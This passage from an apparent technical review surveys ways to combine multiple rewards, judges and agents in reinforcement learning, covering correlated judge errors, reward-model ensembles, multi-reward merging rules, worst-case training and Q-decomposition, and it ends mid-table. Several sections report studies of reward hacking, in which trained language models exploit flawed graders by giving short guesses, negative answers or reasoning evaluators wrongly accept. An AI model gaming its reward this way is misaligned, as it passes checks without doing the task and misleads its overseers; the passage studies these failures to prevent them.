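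Later work supports both findings. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) trained two AI judges that differed only in their fine-tuning seed. The judges' errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second judge to the panel raised its effective number of votes by only 0.11. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on the combined judgements of several models. The reward was smoother than with one evaluator, but accuracy on mathematics problems still fell late in training while the reward kept rising. The model had learned patterns of reasoning that most evaluators accepted even when the solution was wrong.

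### Shaped versions of one reward

Designers who write rewards by hand often add hints that speed up learning, and different hints produce different agents. *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles* (Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues, 2015) tested this on mountain car, a standard problem in which a weak car must first back away from a hill to build up the momentum to climb it. The reward is −1 for every step until the car reaches the goal.

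Each hint starts from a potential, Φ, which rates how promising a situation is. When the car moves from situation s to situation s′, the agent receives an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts future rewards. Suppose γ is 1 and the car passes through situations rated 2, 5 and 3. The extra rewards are 3 and −2, which add up to 1, the last rating minus the first. Any other route between the same two situations earns the same extra total, so the hint cannot make a worse route look better. Harutyunyan and colleagues rely on a 1999 proof that hints of this form never change which policies are best.

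One agent had a potential based on the car's position, another on its height and a third on its speed. The position potential was "flawed by design" because it discourages the car from backing away. All the agents learned from the same random driving, so extra agents needed no extra experience. The combined policy chose actions by a vote based on each agent's ranking of them.

Over 1,000 runs, the position and height agents together did better than either alone. The position agent was ahead early but stopped improving, and from that point the combined policy followed the height agent. The speed agent was the best of the three, and a vote among all three only matched it.

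Voting also removed the need to tune the size of each hint. Harutyunyan and colleagues trained agents with every hint at five scales from 1 to 10,000 and added one agent with no hint. The vote among these 16 agents did as well as the vote among three carefully tuned agents. In a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, a vote among 11 agents ended up doing as well as a vote among only the agents that had the better hint.

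Voting helped because the agents made different mistakes while they were still learning, but it could not have corrected a mistake in the goal itself. If the car's owner also wanted to save fuel, all 16 agents would ignore fuel, because the original reward counts only time.

### Different base models

A builder can also start the agents, or the judges that reward them, from different language models, but the models' errors overlap more than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, they did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Some wrong options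 are more plausible than others, which may explain part of the gap, but an option that misleads every model would also mislead a system that combines them.

Kim and colleagues then estimated what makes two models agree on their errors. On Helm, coming from the same company added only 2.2 percentage points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average models. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, sharing a company added 6.6 points, sharing an architecture added 7.6, and the same gain in accuracy added about 5. Taking the best model from each company may therefore give a builder little variety.

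Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so the measure counts only agreement beyond that:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each sampled its answer from its own probabilities. Expected agreement is the same probability for two independent models that give the correct answer as much probability on average as the real models do and divide the rest evenly among the wrong options.

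For example, suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and are always fully confident. If they were independent, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 = 65.3% of the questions, and κ would be 0. If they are instead both right on 75% and give the same wrong answer on another 10%, they agree on 85%, and κ is (0.85 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.57.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. κ was higher among more accurate models. Question difficulty explained little of this increase, and the cause is unknown.

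They also found that AI judges favour models that resemble them. Across nine judges, the score a judge gave a model had an average correlation of 0.84 with the model's similarity to the judge. Adjusting for the model's accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. An agent trained on such a judge's scores could earn reward by copying the judge's mistakes.

Newer panels show the same overlap. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. The panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes, and the best single judge did about as well as the panel or better. In *SynthAVE* (2026), errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. That panel of 21 judges beat each of its members but was worth only about 2.6 independent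 votes.

Hossain and colleagues compared six leading models with five small open-weight ones on two sets of paired answers, one for general quality and one for safety. The table gives the average correlation between two judges' errors:

| Pair of judges | General quality | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models, same company | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Leading models, different companies | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Two small models | 0.20 | 0.29 |
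| One leading, one small | 0.07 | 0.17 |

Mixing strong and weak models gave the most variety. On the general set, adding the small models to the leading ones raised the effective number of votes from 1.88 to 3.83. However, part of the low correlation between their errors comes from the difference in their error rates. On this set, the leading models were wrong 11% of the time and the small ones 34%. With those error rates, the correlation between two judges' errors cannot exceed about 0.49, even if the weaker judge is wrong whenever the stronger one is.

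More varied panels did not always make better decisions. On the general set, a majority vote of three leading models from different companies was right 93.3% of the time, against 91.5% for the mixed panel. On the safety set, the mixed panel was right more often, 71.3% to 68.0%. Giving judges differently worded instructions did not make their errors less correlated on the general set.

### Rewards written separately

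Using different base models does not help if every agent's reward contains the same mistake. Separate designers might make different mistakes, but most of the experts Booth and colleagues studied made the same one.

Giving designers different situations to think about may work better than adding designers. In the main study in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, 30 people set rewards for a robot moving around a grid. Each person set one reward for five environments together and also a separate reward for each environment. A statistical procedure then combined the five separate rewards. Across this study and another with a robot arm, setting the rewards separately took 51.4% less time. In new environments, the gap between the true reward earned and the best possible was 69.8% smaller. The advantage was largest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features.

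This is good evidence that people set weights more accurately one situation at a time. It is weaker evidence about whether they notice everything that matters, because the experimenters in the grid study supplied the features as a set of sliders and showed each participant the path that the true reward would produce. The statistical procedure also assumes that, given the true reward, each proxy is independent of the others, which is false if a designer makes the same mistake in every environment.

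Another possibility is to generate many rewards and keep a varied set. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two sets of rewards found by automated search. Training with the set chosen for diversity gave an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.795 on grade-school mathematics, while training with the five top-ranked rewards gave 0.789. Repeating the diverse set's training with other random seeds gave 0.789 and 0.771, so the difference could easily be chance.

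### Rewards with opposite biases

If designers know they are unsure about a weight, they can deliberately set it too high in one reward and too low in another. Suppose a delivery drone's true objective is speed plus caution minus noise, each with a weight of 1. Reward 1 gives speed a weight of 1.5 and caution 0.5. Reward 2 gives speed 0.5 and caution 1.5. Both rewards leave out noise because the designers forgot about it.

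| Flight plan | Speed | Caution | Noise | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Mean | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 | 4 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| Slow | 0 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 15 | 10 | 8 |
| Loud compromise | 7 | 7 | 5 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| Quiet compromise | 6 | 6 | 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 11 |

An agent trained on reward 1 alone would choose the fast plan, and one trained on reward 2 alone would choose the slow plan. The mean of the two rewards weighs speed and caution correctly and selects the loud compromise, which is better than either plan. The quiet compromise is better still, but the mean doesn't select it because neither reward measures noise. If the loud compromise had a noise level of 9 instead of 5, its true value would be 5, lower than that of the fast or the slow plan, and the mean would still select it.

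Adding a third reward that is exactly right doesn't solve the problem, because the other two still omit noise and the mean gives it only a third of its proper weight. The loud compromise still scores higher, by about 12.3 to 11.7. To fix this, either all three rewards must include noise or the third must give it three times its proper weight.

The correct weighting also has to lie between the two biased ones. Reward 1 gives caution a third as much weight as speed, and reward 2 gives it three times as much. If caution should get four times as much weight as speed, no weighted average of the two will reach that ratio.

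Neither Eisenstein and colleagues nor Hossain and colleagues tested rewards with deliberately opposite biases. The argument for using such rewards relies on arithmetic and on designers being better at naming a range that contains the right weight than at naming the weight itself.

### A checklist for writing the rewards

- List everything the designers care about before anyone writes a reward. Ask people outside the team, such as the drone's neighbours, what is missing.
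- Put each concern on the list into most of the rewards. If only one reward includes it, averaging will dilute it.
- Where a weight is uncertain, write one reward that sets it clearly too high and another that sets it clearly too low. Use the same units in both.
- Give each designer different situations to work from, and keep the drafts separate until all of them are finished.
- Work out what each reward would pay over a whole episode for doing something useless, such as standing still.
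- Find the best behaviour under each reward and score it under all the others. If every reward favours a behaviour that the designers would reject, change the rewards, because adding agents won't help.
- Avoid near-copies, which can outvote the rest. Hossain and colleagues looked at 319 wrong majority decisions and found that removing one group of judges with similar errors would have corrected 104 of them.
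- Choose base models for accuracy as well as variety, and don't count on different seeds or shaping hints to correct the goal.

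## Merging the rewards before training one agent

A builder can merge the rewards into one and train a single agent on that, rather than training a separate agent on each reward. This takes one training run, and the agent can learn a compromise that no agent trained on just one of the original rewards would choose. But the merged reward is still a proxy, and training will push the agent toward exploiting its flaws.

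### Four rules for merging

Suppose J rewards, R₁ to R_J, each score the same answer.

| Rule | Merged reward | Works best when |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | w₁R₁ + … + w_J R_J | Errors are separate and centred on zero, and the weights are right |
| Minimum | lowest of R₁, …, R_J | At least one reward scores each exploit low, and none badly underrates good behaviour |
| Mean minus penalty | mean − λ × variance of the J scores | Rewards disagree about exploits and agree about good behaviour |
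| Per-reward standardisation | sum of (R_j − m_j)/s_j | Rewards have unrelated units and deserve equal influence |

In the third rule, λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the last, m_j and s_j are the mean and standard deviation of reward j over a group of answers to the same question.

In the four-option example, the penalised mean and standardisation also select option A, like the mean and the minimum. Each exploit has a mean of 4 and a variance of 32, so with λ = 0.1 its penalised mean is 0.8, compared with 10 for A.

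The first three rules depend on the reward scale, the units of each reward. Multiplying all of agent 1's scores by 20 doesn't change which option agent 1 prefers, but it raises the mean of X1 to 80 and the mean of A to only 73.3, so the mean now selects an exploit. The penalised mean also fails, because A's scores are now 200, 10 and 10, which counts as a large disagreement. The minimum still works in this case, but a reward with small units will often be the lowest and so decide the result alone. Standardisation removes the factor of 20.

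None of the four rules rejects option C, the exploit that every agent prefers to A.

### Averaging learned reward models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of these rules on language models. The experimenters used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained five much smaller reward models on its preferences between pairs of answers, using the same data for all five and varying only the random seed. In some runs they flipped 25% of the preferences, because human annotators disagree at least that often.

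They then optimised a language model's answers against the small models and checked the results with the gold model. Overoptimisation occurs when the score being optimised keeps rising while the gold score falls.

One optimisation method was to generate up to 12,500 answers and keep the highest-scoring one. Merging five reward models of 44 million parameters each raised the final gold score over that of a single model by up to about 30% when the preferences were clean and up to about 75% when they were noisy. There was no overoptimisation with the minimum or the penalised mean in either case, but there was with the plain mean when the preferences were noisy.

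Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. Using the minimum or the penalised mean reduced it, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the agent's behaviour moves away from the starting model's. With a single reward model, preventing it took a KL penalty 20 times as large, which greatly reduced performance.

With noisy preferences, the variance among the five rewards grew about 2.5 times during training on the plain mean but only about 20% during training on the penalised mean. This suggests that the penalised mean did better because the agent trained on the plain mean moved towards answers that only some of the reward models overrated.

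This experiment could not detect faults in the gold model, which both supplied the preferences and judged the results. Eisenstein and colleagues later found that merging reward models does not remove faults they all share. The advantage over the mean may also appear only under heavy selection pressure, since Afrin and Shihab found no rule reliably better than the mean at choosing among 32 answers.

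### A proof for unbiased rewards

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give a mathematical argument for averaging. They study training that maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model has moved from the starting model. The best possible policy under this objective has a known form:

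probability of an answer after training ∝ probability before training × exp(reward/β).

An error in the reward therefore multiplies an answer's relative probability by exp(error/β), so the same error is far more harmful when the penalty is weaker. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to choose A or C, and all the agents score A at 10 and C at 11. With β = 10, the trained model chooses C about 1.1 times as often as A. With β = 1 the ratio is 2.7, and with β = 0.1 it is about 22,000.

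Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, as n grows, the expected true reward of a policy trained on the average of n reward models approaches that of a policy trained on the true reward. The guaranteed gap shrinks at a rate of 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many reward models. The proof requires bounded rewards and independent reward models that are right on average about every answer.

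That last condition rules out shared error, and the paper leaves systematic biases to future work. The theorem therefore supports averaging only for errors that Coste and colleagues' random seeds and label noise can produce.

### When merging itself causes the fault

All of these reward models estimated the same thing. Designers also merge rewards that measure different things, as Li and colleagues did with correctness and brevity.

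Their definition of multi-reward hacking compares the merged reward with the true one. Write J_f(π) for a policy's expected merged reward and J*(π) for its expected true reward. The merged reward exhibits multi-reward hacking if, for every policy π_f that maximises it, there is some other policy π with

J_f(π_f) > J_f(π) and J*(π_f) < J*(π).

The definition sets no condition on the individual rewards, so the fault is a property of the combination.

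Suppose a model can either guess an answer or work it out. A guess is always short and is right 10% of the time. A worked answer is right 91% of the time but short only 10%. If correctness and brevity each add 1 to the reward, a guess earns 1.1 on average and a worked answer earns 1.01, so guessing maximizes the reward. But if the designers value correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1, a guess is worth 0.19 to them on average and a worked answer is worth 0.83.

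Merging rewards for brevity and correctness can fail because brevity is easier to achieve. Li and colleagues prove that, in their model, training ends with the policy that always guesses, whatever policy it starts from. This holds for any symmetric rule (one that treats the two rewards alike) that gives credit for achieving just one goal and never gives less credit for achieving both. The proof covers an idealised version of GRPO, a common method that generates a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

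The failure can take a while to appear. In one calculation, the starting policy favoured working over guessing by nine to one. Training first made working more common, which raised the true reward, and only later shifted the policy towards guessing.

Giving brevity a small weight may not reduce its influence under GRPO, which divides each answer's lead over the group average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight answers to a hard question are wrong and two are short. With a brevity weight of 0.1, the two short answers score 0.1 and the others score 0. The average is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.043, so each short answer gets a learning signal of 0.075/0.043, or about 1.73. With a weight of 0.5, both the lead and the standard deviation are five times larger, so the signal is still about 1.73.

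Li and colleagues tested the rules on mathematics problems with two sizes of the language model Qwen3. In the "brief" setting, the second reward paid for answers under 200 tokens (small chunks of text). In the "negative" setting it paid for any final answer below zero, which imitates a flaw in a grader, since only about 5% of the problems have negative answers. The table gives the percentage of new problems that the model solved at least once in four attempts:

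| Reward | 1.7B, brief | 1.7B, negative | 4B, brief | 4B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Correctness only | 48.1 | 48.1 | 63.4 | 63.4 |
| Equal sum | 13.8 | 2.6 | 22.0 | 4.1 |
| 0.9 correctness + 0.1 other | 20.2 | 4.0 | 21.3 | 61.6 |
| Minimum | 14.2 | 38.7 | 21.9 | 5.1 |
| Per-reward standardisation | 15.1 | 3.3 | 21.7 | 2.1 |
| Trust-anchored gating | 45.3 | 49.4 | 58.1 | 63.2 |

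In the brief setting, the equal sum, the minimum and standardisation all produced answers averaging nine tokens. The weight of 0.1 was safe in only one of the four cases. With the smaller model in the negative setting, every weight from 0.1 to 0.5 eventually produced negative answers almost every time.

Taking the minimum makes sense when every reward estimates the whole true objective, as in the work of Coste and colleagues, where it did well. It did not do well here because each reward measures only one part of the objective. A long correct answer has a brevity reward of 0, so its minimum is 0, the same as for a wrong answer. A short guess is occasionally right, so it earns more on average.

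A KL penalty didn't solve the problem either. At a strength of 0.01, training on the summed rewards still collapsed, and at a strength of 1 the model barely learned anything.

Programming tasks gave similar results. The smaller model solved none of the test problems when its training included a reward for finishing within 3 milliseconds, which is too fast for any correct program. It solved 32.5% when trained on correctness alone. With a 30-billion-parameter model in the negative setting, training on the equal sum kept pace with correctness-only training for most of the run, but accuracy then collapsed to 4.4%, compared with 70.8% for correctness alone.

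### Making one reward a condition for the others

The last row of the table is Li and colleagues' own method, trust-anchored gating. It uses one reward as an anchor and gives the other rewards only when an answer satisfies the anchor.

To choose the anchor, the experimenters briefly train a separate copy of the starting model on each reward, using about a thirteenth as much data per copy as in the main run. They then measure how likely each copy's answers are under the starting model, and choose the reward whose copy's answers are most likely. The reasoning is that exploits tend to be strange behaviour that the starting model almost never produces.

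With one anchor and one other reward, and the weight used in the experiments, the merged reward is

anchor × (1 + other)/2.

A wrong answer gets 0 whatever its length, a long correct answer gets 0.5, and a short correct answer gets 1. Li and colleagues prove that, in the two-reward model, training on this reward ends with the policy of working out the answer, as long as working it out sometimes succeeds and correctness is the anchor.

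In the brief setting, the method shortened answers by 33% on the smaller Qwen3 model and 44% on the larger one, but the share of problems solved fell by 3 to 5 percentage points. The drop was larger on two Llama models, which answered 63% to 66% of problems correctly, compared with 77% after training on correctness alone. Some ordinary merging rules did nearly as well there.

Based on the trial runs, correctness was the anchor every time. The copies trained on the other reward moved 2.8 to 23 times as far as those trained on correctness. But a small movement shows only that a reward favours behaviour the starting model already produces, which could still be wrong.

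The experiments also had an unusually reliable anchor, because comparing an answer with the known solution leaves little room for error. Designers with several imperfect versions of one objective have no such check. An agent will still receive reward for an exploit that satisfies the anchor, and will receive more if the exploit also satisfies the other rewards.

### Training against every plausible reward

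The minimum over a few written rewards guards only against faults that at least one of them exposes. Liu and colleagues take the minimum over a much larger set. They start with one proxy, a base policy and an assumed correlation r between the proxy and the true reward. The set S(r) contains every reward that has this correlation with the proxy in the situations the base policy visits, with a fixed mean and variance. Training then looks for the policy with the best worst case:

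maximise over π: the minimum over R in S(r) of J(π, R).

The set includes rewards that depend on things no designer wrote down. For the delivery drone, it could include a reward that penalises noise, as long as that reward has the assumed correlation with the proxy.

Training doesn't have to try the rewards one by one, because the worst case has a formula. Put the proxy in units that give it a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy. Let P be the new policy's expected proxy reward, and let D be the chi-squared divergence, which measures how differently the two policies divide their time among situations and actions. The worst case is

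rP − √(1 − r²) × √(D − P²).

The first term is the gain that can be inferred from the proxy. The second penalises changes in behaviour that the proxy's score doesn't reflect, because all of them could be harmful under an unfavourable true reward.

For example, a bold policy might have P = 3 and D = 25, and a cautious one P = 1 and D = 1.04. If r = 0.96, the bold policy's worst case is 1.76 and the cautious policy's is 0.90, so training selects the bold one. If r = 0.6, the worst cases are −1.4 and 0.44, so training selects the cautious one. The base policy always scores 0.

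If the true reward is in the set, the formula gives a guaranteed minimum improvement over the base policy. The guarantee applies only to policies that stick to actions the base policy sometimes takes, because the correlation places no limit on how bad other actions could be.

Liu and colleagues compared their method with ORPO, the method from *Correlated Proxies*, which trains on the proxy and charges the agent for departing from the base policy. The table gives the true reward in five simulated tasks:

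| Task | Base policy | ORPO | Worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1004 | −666 | −750 |
| Pandemic response | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |

Worst-case training beat the base policy on all five tasks. ORPO beat worst-case training on three but fell below the base policy on pandemic response, where the proxy leaves out political costs. ORPO had the advantage of being tuned with the true reward, which real designers wouldn't have. Measured by the worst reward in the set, worst-case training scored far higher than ORPO, with −268 against about −19,600 in traffic. On the language-model task, an ensemble of reward models reached a true reward of 16.12, only slightly above the base policy.

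The weak point is the choice of r. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result, a method that doesn't require the true reward. In traffic, they chose 0.3. Of the values from 0.1 to 0.8, only 0.3 and 0.4 gave a policy better than the base policy.

Another version limited the set of rewards to weighted sums of known features, which raised the true reward on pandemic response to −9.9, the best result on that task. But its protection depended on the list of features. When the evaluation added the missing political feature, this version's worst case fell from 0.65 to −0.17. Restricting the set makes training less cautious, but it also removes the rewards that would have covered a concern missing from the list.

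### When two sources contradict each other

Designers may have two conflicting sources of evidence about one true reward. In an example from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always chooses cake. The standard way to combine evidence is Bayes' rule, which takes each possible true reward and multiplies together the probabilities of the pieces of evidence under that reward.

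That works if the model of each source is right. If one model is wrong, the product can be absurd. Suppose toast, cake and pasta start out equally plausible as Alice's favourite. Her words alone give toast a probability of 0.9, pasta 0.0999 and cake 0.0001. Her past choices alone give cake 0.9, pasta 0.0999 and toast 0.0001. Multiplying gives 0.00009 for toast, 0.00009 for cake and about 0.01 for pasta. Rescaled to add up to 1, these give pasta a probability of 98%, although each source alone gave it only about 10%.

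Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose retreating to a broader distribution, one that keeps many rewards plausible until the agent learns more. Meanwhile the agent should do what is useful under most of them and avoid closing off options. They want the distribution to have four properties:

- It includes every reward that takes each feature's weight from one source or the other, in case each source is wrong about different features.
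- It includes intermediate trade-offs. If one source says Alice wants the fastest flight and the other says she wants the cheapest, she might prefer one that costs $2 and takes five hours to the extremes of $1 for nine hours and $9 for one hour.
- It is informative about behaviour. If both sources lead to the same behaviour, most rewards in the distribution should lead to it too.
- It is balanced, giving the behaviours favoured by the two sources about equal probability.

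Multitask Inverse Reward Design builds a distribution over rewards by blending the behaviour of two agents, each following one of the two original rewards. For each draw, it picks a random fraction, simulates behaviour with that fraction coming from the first agent and the rest from the second, and finds a single reward that would explain the mixture.

The method has the last two properties but not the first two. A variant that also simulates agents following the feature-by-feature combinations has the first two properties and balance, but is informative only when all of those combinations lead to the same behaviour. Adding the rewards together gives one reward instead of a distribution, so it covers neither the mixed rewards nor the intermediate trade-offs.

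In the simulated kitchen, one source strongly favoured cake and the other toast. The original method turned the flour into dough, which both need, while the variant saved it in case the owner wanted pasta. Making dough is better if the owner is certain to want cake or toast, but saving the flour is better if the owner turns out to want pasta, so no method can do best in both cases.

In another test, both sources favoured cake, one of them only weakly. Every method made the cake except one that added random noise around the average reward and so allowed for the possibility that the owner disliked cake. When one source favoured cake and the other toast, at widely different strengths, the original method and its variant were least likely to let the stronger reward dominate, but they sometimes did nothing when they should have made dough.

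The tests used a small grid world and five random seeds. Each reward drawn from the distribution requires its own round of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. The authors warn that this could take too much computation in realistic settings.

### One merged reward or several agents

| | Merged reward | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Training | One run, computing every reward | One run for each reward |
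| Use | One agent | Every agent, plus an arbitrator |
| Information when choosing | One combined judgement | Each agent's vote or scores |
| Changing the weights | Usually requires retraining | Requires only a new setting in the arbitrator |

Merging makes the fullest use of the rewards during training, because the agent learns the combined reward for each option it tries and can discover that A beats the exploits. An agent trained on only one reward may spend most of its time on its own exploit and rarely try A, so its score for A may be unreliable.

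Separate agents preserve more information than one agent trained on a merged reward. If the merged reward averages three scores and gives an answer 4 points, the trained agent's behaviour doesn't show whether the scores were 4, 4 and 4 or 12, 0 and 0. An arbitrator with all three scores can treat these cases differently, for example by asking a person about the second. Builders who merge rewards can still log each one during training, which would have revealed the rise in short, wrong answers in Li and colleagues' experiments. They lose that check after deployment unless they keep the reward functions running.

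The two approaches also differ in who chooses the weights and when. Designers who merge the rewards choose the weights before training, without having seen the behaviour they will produce. If the agents are trained separately, whoever runs the arbitrator can choose the weights after watching the agents and can use different weights for different users. This makes mistakes easier to fix, but it also lets an operator switch off a safety reward by setting its weight to zero. Rewarded soups, a method that averages the parameters of separately trained models, also allows the weights to change after training while running only one network.

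## Adding up the agents' value estimates

When each reward has its own agent, the arbitrator can choose an action by adding up the agents' action values. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) calls this method Q-decomposition. The result depends on what each agent assumes about later decisions. If every agent assumes that it will be in control from the next step, the system can do nothing forever, even when all the rewards are correct.

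### How Q-decomposition works

Each step of the process has four parts:

1. Every agent reports its action value for each available action, based on its own reward.
2. The arbitrator adds up the values for each action and takes the action with the largest total.
3. Every agent observes the action and the new situation, and receives its own reward.
4. Every agent updates its estimate for the action taken.

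Summing the estimates always selects the same option as averaging them. In the four-option example, it therefore selects A over X1, X2 and X3, but C over A.

In part 4, the agent moves its estimate towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the next action. With the learning method Sarsa, the next action is the one the arbitrator actually takes, while with Q-learning it is the one the agent itself values most, whether or not the arbitrator will take it.

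Russell and Zimdars found that the combined policy is optimal with Sarsa but not with local Q-learning. To see why Sarsa works, write rⱼ for agent j's reward, s′ for the next situation, a* for the action that the arbitrator takes there and γ for the discount factor. Once learning has settled, each agent's estimate satisfies

Qⱼ(s, a) = expected value of [rⱼ + γQⱼ(s′, a*)].

Adding these equations for all the agents gives the same equation for the total reward r and the total value Q:

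Q(s, a) = expected value of [r + γQ(s′, a*)].

The arbitrator always takes the action with the largest total, so Q(s′, a*) is the maximum of Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′. With that substitution, the equation becomes the Bellman optimality equation, which only the values of the best policy satisfy. The group therefore behaves like a single agent trained on the total reward. The argument requires all the agents to use the same discount factor and to see the whole situation. Any random exploration must also decrease to zero over time, because exploratory actions affect Sarsa's value estimates.

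"Optimal" here means best for the sum of the agents' rewards. If none of the delivery drone's rewards accounts for noise, Q-decomposition will find the same loud flight plan as an agent trained on the summed reward.

### A system that waits forever

Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what goes wrong with Q-learning. Each agent now counts its own best next action, so the total satisfies

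Q(s, a) = expected value of [r + γ × (sum over agents of max Qⱼ(s′, a′))].

The correct equation uses the maximum of the sum, not the sum of the maxima. The sum of the maxima is always at least as large, because it uses each agent's highest-valued action, while the agents must all share one action. The two are equal only if some action is best for every agent, so the overestimate appears where the agents disagree about the best action. Agents trained on deliberately different rewards may disagree often.

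Suppose a system can go to goal 1, go to goal 2 or wait. Reaching goal 1 earns agent 1 a reward of 1, reaching goal 2 earns agent 2 a reward of 1, and reaching either goal ends the task. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agents learn these values:

| Action | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to goal 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Go to goal 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Each agent values waiting at 0.9 because it assumes it will go to its own goal on the next step. The arbitrator waits, but the same values apply on the next step, so it keeps waiting and earns 0 when it could have earned 1.

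This can happen even when the rewards contain no mistake. If the designers value each goal at 1, the two rewards add up to the true objective. Breaking ties at random would not help, because waiting scores higher than going.

If the goals are worth r₁ and r₂ and the discount factor is γ, the system waits whenever γ(r₁ + r₂) is greater than both r₁ and r₂. It therefore waits at any discount factor above 0.5 if the goals are equal, and above 0.8 if they are worth 1 and 4.

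Laroche and colleagues call a situation like this an attractor. In another of their examples, an agent stands against a wall with three fruits, each two steps away in a different direction. Moving towards one fruit takes it further from the other two. Pushing against the wall scores 3γ² and moving towards a fruit scores γ + 2γ³. At γ = 0.9 the scores are 2.43 and 2.36, so the agent pushes against the wall indefinitely. At γ = 0.4 they are 0.48 and 0.53, so it moves towards a fruit.

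Removing the option to stand still doesn't always help. In an earlier version of the paper, Laroche and colleagues describe an agent in an open square of four cells with eight fruits around it. At discount factors above 0.5, it keeps moving between the four cells and never eats.

A task has no attractors if no action is ever worse for any agent than losing a turn, because the agents' summed values then cannot favour waiting. This condition can hold in scheduling, where each agent is responsible for the progress of one job. It fails in navigation, because a step towards one goal is often a step away from another.

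For navigation, Laroche and colleagues prove that there are no attractors if every move can be reversed, no reward is negative and the discount factor γ is at most 1/(number of actions − 1). With four directions of movement, the limit is 1/3. This makes the system very short-sighted, since a reward ten steps later counts for less than 1/50,000 as much as an immediate one.

Harutyunyan and colleagues also used Q-learning for their mountain-car agents, but those agents all had the same underlying goal. The agents' hints do not change which actions are best, so once the agents have learned accurate values, they agree on the best action and the overestimate disappears.

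### Three ways to train the agents

A builder can avoid attractors by changing the future that each agent assumes. Laroche and colleagues compare three assumptions: the agent will follow its own best policy, the system will act at random, or the arbitrator will stay in control. In the example with two goals, they give these values for waiting:

| Assumed future | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Sum | Arbitrator's choice |
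|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own best policy | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | Wait |
| Random actions | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.86 | Either goal |
| Arbitrator's policy, which goes to goal 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | Goal 1 |

The conflict disappears if every agent assumes that future actions will be random, because they all then assume the same future. Their estimates add up to the true value of acting at random under the total reward. But these estimates make risky places look worse than they are. An agent that assumes it will act at random would avoid a narrow bridge that a competent policy could cross safely.

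Even so, the random assumption can work well. Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, tested it on a ten-by-ten grid with five fruits scattered over ten possible locations. They gave one neural network a separate output for each location and trained each output on its own reward. This network learned the task better than an identical one trained on the total reward with DQN, a standard form of deep Q-learning. It did best when its outputs were trained assuming random actions.

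In principle, the agents learn the optimal values if each one assumes that later actions will follow the arbitrator's policy, as with Sarsa. But designers often show each agent only part of the situation to make learning faster. An agent that sees only one fruit, for example, can't predict when the arbitrator will turn aside to avoid a danger. The proof of optimality then fails, and the estimates aren't guaranteed to converge, although they did in all of Laroche and colleagues' experiments.

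*Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) describes the same choice in later deep-learning methods. Van Seijen and colleagues' method normally uses each reward's own best next action, while a similar method, RD², uses the action that is best for the sum.

### Testing the three methods in Pac-Boy

Laroche and colleagues compared the methods on Pac-Boy, a simplified version of Ms. Pac-Man. The player moves around a maze with 76 positions, 75 of which each have a 50% chance of containing a fruit. The player gains 1 point for eating a fruit and loses 10 for touching either of two randomly moving ghosts. A game ends when the player has eaten all the fruit or after 300 steps. A perfect player could expect 37.5 points, while random play scores about −80.

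The game has about 10²⁸ possible states, too many to list in a table. The experimenters therefore assigned one agent to each possible fruit and one to each ghost. A fruit agent received only the player's position, so it had 76 states to learn about. A ghost agent received the positions of the player and its ghost, which gave it 5,776 states. On average, 39.5 agents were active at the start of a game.

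| Assumed future | Discount factor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own best policy | 0.4 | Near the maximum, and the best overall |
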